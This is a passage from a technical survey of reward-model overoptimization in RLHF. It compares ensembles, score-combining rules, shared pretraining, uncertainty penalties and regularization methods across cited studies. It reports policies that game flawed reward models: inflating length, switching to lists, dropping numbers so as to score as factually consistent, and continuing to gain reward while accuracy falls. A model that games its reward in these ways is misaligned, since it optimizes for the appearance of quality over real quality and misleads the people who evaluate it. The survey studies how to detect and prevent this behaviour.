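| B | 4.0, 1.0, 1.5, 3.5, 3.0 | 2.60 | 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.93 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.00 | 4.9 | 0.004 | 4.998 |

The mean picks B over A because three members score B highly. The minimum and the penalized mean are more conservative and pick A, which all five members score similarly. Picking A avoids a mistake if B is flawed and only some members overrate it, but is a mistake if B is unusually good and only some members score it accurately.

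Response C is worse than both A and B, but all five members overrate it, so it gets the highest combined score under every rule. A larger λ does not help because the members' scores for C have almost no variance to penalize.

The same limit appears in a simple model of the errors. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and a share ρ of that variance comes from an error common to all members. If the remaining errors are independent, the error of the mean has variance

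σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ² and ten to 0.55σ², but adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ². The disagreement between members doesn't reflect the shared error, which cancels when we subtract the mean. The formula also underestimates the error for optimized responses, because optimization favours responses with large shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise cautions that the covariance of errors is not a complete model of adversarial optimization.

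It is easy to overlook that the penalized mean depends on the scale of the scores and the minimum on the number of members. Halving every score in the table halves the means but quarters the variances, and B then beats A by 1.13 to 1.00. A team should therefore standardize the scores before choosing λ, or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which scales in proportion to the scores. For the minimum, if the scores for a response are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the lowest of five is on average 1.16s below the mean and the lowest of ten 1.54s, so adding members makes the rule more conservative even if they are no better than the existing ones.

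### Aligning the zero points first

The Bradley-Terry loss does not change when a constant is added to all the scores for a prompt, so each reward model can learn a different constant. Suppose the first of the five models scores every response to this prompt 10 points lower than in the table. A's scores become −8.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and B's become −6.0, 1.0, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.0. The first model now gives both responses their lowest score, so the minimum rule depends only on that model and selects B. The penalized mean also selects B, with a score of −5.3 against −8.0 for A, because most of the variance now comes from the offset.

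The mean does not have this problem. The offset lowers the mean score of every response to the prompt by 2 points, so B still leads A by 0.6.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) aligned the zero points during training by adding the per-pair penalty described earlier, the squared sum of a pair's two scores, with a weight of 0.01. This pulls the average score for each prompt towards zero in every model. The penalty was unnecessary for their reward models trained on labels for single responses, because those labels fix the zero point.

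A team can put the scores of finished reward models on a common scale without retraining. For each prompt, it can sample perhaps 16 responses from the starting policy and subtract each model's average score on them from that model's scores for the prompt. A model whose scores vary twice as much as the others' still has twice the influence on the mean. Dividing each model's scores by its typical standard deviation within a prompt makes the models' influence more equal.

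### Conservative rules against noisy labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In the main experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate how often annotators disagree. They trained reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters and used them to optimize a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

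Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. They trained for five epochs and ranked 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly. As with weight averaging, a team that trains for only one or two epochs may benefit less from ensembling.

In best-of-n sampling up to n=12,500, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models reached final gold scores about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy labels. Combining scores by the minimum or the penalized mean did not lead to overoptimization in either case, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

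These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the gold score's arbitrary zero point. Win rates do not depend on it and are more modest. With noisy labels, responses selected by the 44-million-parameter ensembles beat those selected by a single model 58% of the time under all three rules. The next table gives win rates for the other two sizes, also with noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Method | Mean | Penalized mean |
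|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For the larger models under best-of-n, nearly all of the benefit came from having several models, and the choice of rule for combining their scores added little. The rule mattered more in PPO training, where averaging the scores of five tiny models was hardly better than using just one.

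With PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final score was clearly lower. An ensemble is therefore better seen as a way to use a weaker KL penalty than as a substitute for one. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak.

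The variance between the members' scores helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, this variance grew about 2.5-fold during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20% during training on the penalized mean with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean had evidently moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked, and the results were similar when 35% of the labels were reversed.

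The sample outputs are less reassuring than the curves. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained on the penalized mean avoided the repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south, and said that people could reach it by ferry. The ensemble had improved the style but had not removed the factual error, which models of this size could hardly have detected.

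### Members that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022) had already given reason to doubt that different seeds produce different enough ensemble members. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, they tried to use disagreement between members to choose which comparisons people should label. Labels should be most informative where the members disagree, so choosing those comparisons could achieve the same accuracy with fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues had found that this helped in about three quarters of their robot and Atari tasks.

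Gleave and Irving trained an ensemble of reward models, each with 417 million parameters, on the Reddit summarization data. Each member had its own random output layer and its own random half of the comparisons, and training adjusted all its weights. To choose training data, they repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the one with the most disagreement between the members' predictions, until the training data contained 4,096 comparisons. This gave no better accuracy than adding comparisons at random.

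To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true preference probability for every pair, so they could measure each prediction's error directly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose slightly with more members and larger models but never exceeded 0.36, so disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so they gave a good estimate of how often it erred overall.

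Gleave and Irving suspected that the members of their ensemble were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Testing this requires several pretraining runs, which most teams cannot afford. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

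The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models diverged once the team used them to select responses. A typical summary scored 0.67. When a 3-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave that summary 2.88, but other models from the same pretraining run gave it only 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. The gain over a typical summary was therefore 89% of the selecting model's figure when scored by models from the same run, and 76% when scored by models from other runs. Two models from the same run selected the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs only 26%.

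This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion. Reward models from one pretraining run share errors that models from another run do not have, so an ensemble built from a single run cannot detect those errors.

### How much separate pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models in two ways, with all members from one pretraining run or each from a different one. They selected the response with the highest mean score from 64 samples for summarization and 32 for dialogue. The table shows how often the selected responses beat ordinary ones from the starting policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data.

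| Task | Size of each model | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
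| Helpful dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles beat single models in every row, and separate pretraining increased the advantage. Single models were also worse on both tasks according to a second judge, a prompted PaLM 2 model that was not trained on the preference data. With this judge, the advantage of separate pretraining was significant on summaries but not on dialogue.

The rule for combining scores mattered less than whether the ensemble members were pretrained separately. On summarization, the largest models with separately pretrained members had win rates of 90.0% using the mean, 89.5% using the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% using the median and 88.3% using the minimum. The conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean only for the smallest models on this task.

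The table also helps in choosing between an ensemble and a single larger model on a fixed compute budget. Five 770-million-parameter models need somewhat more compute to score a response than one 3-billion-parameter model. The ensemble's win rate was 85.0% on summaries and 79.2% on dialogue, compared with 85.3% and 77.9% for the single model. One 770-million-parameter model beat an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models on both tasks, by 7.1 points on summaries. It therefore makes sense to try a larger reward model first. An ensemble makes more sense when no larger pretrained model is available or within the training budget.

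The team used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty. The next table shows the average scores the larger T5 model gave the resulting summaries. The penalty weakens from left to right, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, so a score that falls in that direction indicates overoptimization.

| Reward model | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
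|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five, same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five, different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Single, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

At the weakest penalty, every version got much worse with 220 million parameters, and only the ensemble with separate pretraining kept improving with 770 million. Measured overoptimization was also greater with the PaLM 2 judge than with the T5 judge, which had been trained on the same preferences as the reward models.

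Few teams will pretrain five language models, but many can download base models from different developers, which should differ from each other at least as much as T5 models pretrained with different seeds. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, however, three reward models from outside the policy's lineage barely improved the policy. The evidence for that pattern is thin, so a mixed ensemble is still worth trying, as long as a short PPO run confirms the benefit.

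### Errors that the members shared

Judges' scores can hide systematic faults, so Eisenstein and colleagues also inspected what the trained policies wrote. They compared ensembles of 770-million-parameter models from separate pretraining runs with the individual members and measured five changes:

- In dialogue, about half of the responses turned into lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of responses in the preference data had this format, with no detectable difference between preferred and rejected ones.
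- Reddit summaries doubled in length with the ensemble. In the data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the original post also doubled, although the data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- News summaries became much shorter when the reward was for factual consistency with the article.
- The same news summaries left out numbers. A summary without numbers cannot get one wrong, so omission is an easy way to score well on consistency.

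Averaging could not prevent these changes, because enough members rewarded each of them. The list format is the most troubling case for a practitioner, because the preference data showed no sign that people liked lists. Checking the data for biases beforehand would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer the explanation that ensembles are informative about responses close to the line between good and bad, where their members tend to disagree. Optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where the members can all extend the same pattern in the same direction, as in the earlier example of answer length.

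On the factual consistency task, ensembles also improved results only slightly, and the two kinds differed little. The team suspects that every reward model on this task favoured the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and that they do the same for PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, since Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimization when they used ensembles with PPO and no KL penalty. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the labels and from how each team measured quality.

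Coste's labels came from a gold reward model, with some reversed at random to add errors. These errors have no pattern that carries over to new responses. Ensemble members that see the data in different orders can memorize the errors differently, and the ensemble can average out or flag the resulting mistakes. Eisenstein's labels came from people, whose preferences contain patterns that every competent reward model learns, such as a liking for longer summaries.

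The gold model in Coste's experiments also defined quality, so if it and the small reward models all overrated long answers, longer answers would have counted as better. Eisenstein and colleagues could find such faults because they used a second judge from outside the training data and examined the text of the answers.

The two studies also applied different amounts of optimization, and neither consistently applied more. Coste's best-of-n tests went up to 8.4 nats and Eisenstein's to at most 3.2, so Eisenstein's provide little evidence about how the minimum or the penalized mean performs under extreme selection. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence. They point out that Coste's method, which measures the score and the KL divergence throughout a single run, can measure a policy before it has fully exploited the reward at a given KL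 divergence.

Label noise may also explain the disagreement about which combining rule works best. In Coste's experiments, the mean failed when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In Eisenstein's, the conservative rules did best only for the smallest and least accurate models on summaries. A reasonable policy is to start with the mean and switch to a conservative rule if the best-of-n curve starts to fall.

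### Shared backbones, adapters and dropout

Five reward models with 8 billion parameters each need 80 gigabytes of memory for their weights alone, at two bytes per weight, and every score takes five times the compute of a single model. Several less demanding designs share most of the network between ensemble members.

The ensemble that needs the least memory and compute is one reward model with several output heads, because each extra head adds almost none of either. The network turns a response into a vector of features h, and head i computes the score wᵢ · h from its own weights wᵢ. Two heads that fit the training comparisons equally well can give different scores to responses whose features point in directions that those comparisons didn't cover. But if the network gives a bad response the same features as a good one, every head gives both responses the same score.

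*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a multi-head reward model with a full ensemble. Both had three members and used the minimum of the members' scores. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under PPO with a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual, while the two ensembles did about as well as each other. Each of the full ensemble's three members trained for three epochs and the multi-head model trained for one, so the full ensemble took about nine times as much compute to train.

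The result is encouraging, but the full ensemble was a weak baseline. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members on the grounds that earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gap between three members and four. Eisenstein's results also suggest that members are too similar even when fine-tuned separately, and heads on one network share far more than separately fine-tuned models do.

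Low-rank adaptation is an intermediate design. The ensemble members share a frozen language model, but each learns its own small correction to the weights, called an adapter, so they can develop different features. Fu and Xue cite a direct comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Adapters save memory but not scoring compute, because each one changes the computation inside the network and therefore needs its own pass through the whole model.

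Another option, which needs no extra training, is to leave dropout on while scoring. Repeated passes through one reward model then give slightly different scores, and the passes can be treated as an ensemble. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, averaged four such passes for each of four public reward models. They measured how well each model separated good responses from bad ones and how similarly it scored equally good ones. The average of the two measures did not improve for any of the models, and for one it fell from 69.2 to 63.3. This is unsurprising, because the passes share all of the model's learned weights.

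### Disagreement as a warning

Every method that lowers the reward where ensemble members disagree assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this formally, requiring that some increasing function of the uncertainty bound the expected error. Response C in the table at the start violates this condition. Singha's method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and also worked on simulated robots, but those experiments used ensembles that estimate future reward, not language reward models.

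Recent experiments with language models give little support to the assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using four language models from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) to judge whether each solution was correct. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". It was smoother than the reward from a single judge, but accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward continued to rise.

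This experiment is a harder test of diversity than varying the seed, since the four judges came from separate developers. The reward was the plain mean of their scores, so the experiment did not test the conservative rules. One of the judges was also the policy itself, which changed during training. Still, the result shows that judges from different developers can share weaknesses, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reaches the same conclusion from earlier work. That paper also reports that selecting examples by disagreement did not help in its own three-seed experiment, as Gleave and Irving had found in theirs.

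Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, with weak, medium and strong penalties for moving away from the starting model. They then optimized each version against three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters. Average disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09 across the three versions, and their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 and 146.

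The evidence is weak. Three values have a one in six chance of falling into a given order, so the reported significance level of below 5% cannot be right. The damage measure divides the reward by its starting value, which depends on an arbitrary zero point, and for one version the measure reached about −3 million. Even if the results are taken at face value, disagreement rose by only 16% while damage rose almost fivefold, so it would have been hard to choose a level of disagreement that should trigger an alarm.

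A more limited use of uncertainty estimates is to decide which score differences to ignore. Reward models often give different scores to equally good answers, and a policy can learn to exploit the difference. When Viswanathan and colleagues asked a public reward model about winners at Wimbledon in 2019, it gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Hsieh Su-wei −8.2, though both are correct. Their method estimates the noise in each score from the spread of four dropout passes. If two scores have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the method treats their difference as normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². It groups responses together if every pair is likely enough to differ in score by less than a threshold Δ. Each group then gets a whole-number reward based on its rank.

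For this reward model, Δ was 10 and the required probability was 80%. If both scores had a standard deviation of 2, the probability that the scores for the Djokovic and Hsieh answers differ by less than 10 would be 86%, so the two answers could receive the same reward.

The team tested the grouped rewards with four reward models, three tasks and two strengths of KL penalty. Policies improved by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant declines. But one of the averages fell from 51.6% to 33.4% on mathematics problems because a single run failed, a drop that wasn't significant only because the spread between runs was so large. Grouping added about 15% to the training time. Because grouping ignores small differences whatever their cause, it can suppress a small bias even if every possible ensemble member shares it, but it would not remove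 a large shared error such as the one in response C.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses instead

Since members can agree on an unfamiliar response and all be wrong, a penalty can target unfamiliarity directly. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposes a reward model designed to report more uncertainty the further a response lies from its training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get a similar signal from one ordinary reward model:

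1. Sample typical responses from the policy.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for those responses.
3. For each new response, measure the squared prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, with both on a standardized scale.

The small network predicts features well for responses like those it was trained on and badly for others. A large error therefore means the response is unusual, even if several reward models would agree on its score.

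The team used a language model with 3 billion parameters and selected the best of n answers, with n up to 512. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n=512 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The small network had trained only on responses to GSM8K problems.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
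|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. Adding the penalty prevented most of that decline, but the penalty alone did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the harder tasks. The reward model was evidently so poor on the harder tasks that ignoring it worked best, a problem that no method of combining scores could have fixed.

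Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a response first out of 1,000 although it was wrong and lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A network trained on typical responses learns the usual format, so it can reject many failures without detecting mathematical errors.

When the small network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9% at n=512. A more powerful predictor matched the features more closely but selected worse answers, because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

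Yu and colleagues tested the penalty only with best-of-n, where the policy stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy's typical responses change, and a penalty based on its early responses would keep the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. It would also penalize responses that are unusual because they are better. A team that tries the penalty should therefore use an independent judge to check whether the responses rejected because of it are worse.

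## Comparing the techniques on unfamiliar data

Readers cannot tell which technique works best from gains reported in different papers, because each team used its own base model, data and tests. A few teams have compared several techniques under the same conditions. GRM, the method that keeps the language-modelling head, did well in most of these comparisons, but the ranking changes with the base model, the amount of data and the test.

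### GRM, margins, smoothing and ensembles

Yang and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets. They ran every method below with 400,000 training comparisons and again with 40,000:

- ordinary Bradley-Terry training
- a margin loss, −log σ(m − d), where m is the margin and d is the gap between the two responses' ratings, so a clear winner has to score further ahead
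- label smoothing with ε = 0.1
- an ensemble of three models with different seeds, using the mean score
- GRM

The familiar test set contained 8,000 other comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The unfamiliar test sets were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which has people's judgments of chatbot answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 |
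|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| Margin loss | 72.0 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 68.5 | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 73.2 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 73.0 |

GRM's advantage over ordinary training was larger on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training comparisons, it scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary training on the familiar Unified-Feedback data, compared with 2.2 points higher on MT-Bench and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. Its accuracy also fell less when the training dataset was smaller.

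The ranking of the other methods is less stable. The ensemble beat GRM on MT-Bench with 400,000 comparisons, but with 40,000 it fell behind label smoothing, which came last on HHH-Alignment. HHH-Alignment is so small that a gap of 2 or 3 points there could easily be due to chance.

The reversals were larger on RewardBench. Yang and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter models on it, and tried GRM with both a two-layer and a linear reward head.

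| Method | 2 billion, 400,000 | 2 billion, 40,000 | 7 billion, 400,000 | 7 billion, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Margin loss | 70.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.3 |
| GRM, two-layer head | 70.8 | 66.8 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| GRM, linear head | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |

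With 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing lowered the smaller model's score by 3.4 points and raised the larger one's by 3.9. The margin loss raised the smaller model's score and lowered the larger one's. Most of the change in the larger model's score came from reasoning, where it scored 57.9 with ordinary training, 79.7 with smoothing and 43.6 with the margin loss. Smoothing also lowered the larger model's safety score by 7 points, which could matter to a team even though the average rose.

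The team then optimized policies against reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling up to n=405, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. In PPO without a KL penalty, the gold score fell early under the baseline methods but rose under GRM. But the gold model has the same base model as the 7-billion-parameter reward models, so it may make the same errors.

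In one sample from the PPO runs, a user asked how to get a kite into the air. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum score, a conservative rule, soon began repeating a few nonsense words, while the policy trained on the mean score gave sensible advice.

### Unequal tuning in the GRM comparison

Yang and colleagues used a single value of ε for label smoothing but tried several values of GRM's regularization strength α, comparing them on the test benchmarks themselves, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Such tuning can change a result as much as the choice of method. For a variant of GRM with a slightly different text-generation loss, lowering α from 0.005 to 0.001 raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 72.4% to 80.7% with 40,000 training comparisons. With α at 0.005, GRM would have looked no better than the ensemble.

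The formula that the paper prints for label smoothing also contains an error. It reads

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(m),

which at ε = 0.1 is just 0.8 times the ordinary loss and smooths nothing. This may be only a misprint. If the code contains the same error, the rows for smoothing and ordinary training differ only by chance, and the gaps of up to 3.9 points between them show how much two runs can vary. Either way, these tables are weak evidence against label smoothing.

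The choice of measure can also favour the proposed method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard information that does not help it predict preferences. An appendix compares InfoRM with other reward models by looking for outliers among the policies' responses in InfoRM's own feature space. This measure could miss any failure that InfoRM's features do not capture.

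### A newer base model narrows the gaps

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the comparison using Gemma 2, the successor to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Yang and colleagues used. They added InfoRM and their own method, BNRM, which represents each response by 1,024 non-negative factors. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, and training pushes most factors and weights towards zero, which should make the reward model rely less on shortcuts. The next table gives percentage accuracy for Gemma 2 trained on 400,000 comparisons.

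| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 77.5 |
| Margin loss | 77.3 | 85.9 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.4 | 79.2 |
| Ensemble | 76.9 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 78.2 |
| GRM | 78.9 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| InfoRM | 77.3 | 85.4 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| BNRM | 78.8 | 88.2 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

On HHH-Alignment, GRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from 6.4 points with the older base model to 1.8 with Gemma 2. With 40,000 comparisons, the lead shrank from 8.4 points to 1.3. The ensemble scored lower than ordinary training on this test.

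Upgrading the base model helped more than most of the techniques. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2 with 40,000 comparisons scored 84.2% on HHH-Alignment and 75.7% on RewardBench. GRM on the older base model, with ten times the data, scored 79.8% on HHH-Alignment and at most 71.5% on RewardBench.

Duan and colleagues also trained models after reversing 25% of the labels at random. With the older base model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 61.5% for ordinary training, 66.7% with label smoothing, 67.7% with the margin loss, 76.0% with GRM and 78.3% with BNRM. With 400,000 comparisons, label smoothing scored 6 points below ordinary training. GRM beat ordinary training in 15 of 16 combinations of base model, dataset size and test, but its advantage was close to zero with Gemma 2 and 400,000 comparisons. Their table of results with reversed labels does not include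 ensembles.

Some of the paper's figures for the older base model cannot be compared fairly. With 400,000 comparisons, GRM scored 2.1 to 3.5 points higher with noisy labels than with clean ones on three of the four tests. Reversing labels should not improve a reward model. The gain probably appears because most of the clean baseline results come from Yang and colleagues' published figures, whereas Duan and colleagues trained the noisy models themselves. Differences between two teams' training runs can thus be larger than most of the gaps between techniques.

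The paper's policy results also need correcting. For one of their two policies, Duan and colleagues report an average of 62.25 over eight benchmarks with BNRM, compared with 55.68 for the starting policy and at most 57.85 with other reward models. But the eight listed scores average 62.1 for the starting policy and 63.9 for the best alternative to BNRM. Unless the printed averages include a benchmark missing from the table, BNRM barely improved this policy. For the other policy, BNRM still ranks first after the same correction, but its gain over the starting policy falls from 12.2 points to 7.5, and most of the remaining gain comes from a single trivia benchmark.

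RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the worse response has the more attractive style, directly test shared bias. Ordinary training scored 33.6% on them and GRM scored 32.0%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. BNRM scored 2.7 points higher than ordinary training. It also cut the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.49 to 0.12, so most of the remaining errors must have had causes other than a simple preference for length.

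### Techniques compared after policy training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies with several methods and chose each method's settings by its win rate with the gold judge. This is fairer than tuning only one method, but all the results are somewhat optimistic because the same judge also scored the final results.

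The ensemble had three reward models and used a penalty for disagreement. Its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total capacity similar. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO) discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. SignCert-PO, the team's own method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes, for each response,

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

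where A is the response's score minus the group's average score, h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The result is the smallest change to the reward head's weights that would reverse the sign of A. Responses with a low value have less influence on the policy, and the lowest can even push it the other way. The table gives win rates against reference responses.

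| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
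| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on summaries in all four cases. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they started, and the ensemble mainly prevented that decline. Using larger ensemble members did not fix the poor result for the smallest policy. Several entries come from a single run, including the ensemble's results in the last four rows, so small differences there are weak evidence.

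BSPO's results varied even more. Ono and colleagues implemented BSPO themselves because they could not find public code. The original paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), also trained its reward model with the kind of regularization GRM uses, so its results do not isolate the effect of either technique.

The best policy-training method can depend on how strong the reward model is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a grid search over the strength of every method at every model size, and two repetitions of the whole pipeline for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the reward model was weak, gradient regularization, which discourages large policy gradients, clearly beat a KL penalty. It also beat reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's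 reference model. With the strongest reward model, reference resets were slightly ahead.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

All the techniques above work with the original comparisons. Fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses can supply information that the original dataset lacks.

The reward model in the earlier example overrates one response in 1,000. Among 1,000 random pairs from the starting policy, only about two contain one overrated response and one normal one. If training against the reward model raises the share of overrated responses to half, about 500 of 1,000 fresh pairs contain one of each, and the new labels can correct the mistake. A team should not wait too long, however, because once the share reaches 99%, most pairs contain two overrated responses and only about 20 contain one of each. Pairing each new response with one from the starting policy avoids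 this problem.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training on AlpacaFarm, with fresh comparisons in each. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs, and they trained a new reward model and then a 410-million-parameter policy. Most of the trained reward models had 70 million parameters. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, far more than is usual in this field.

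The team varied three choices:

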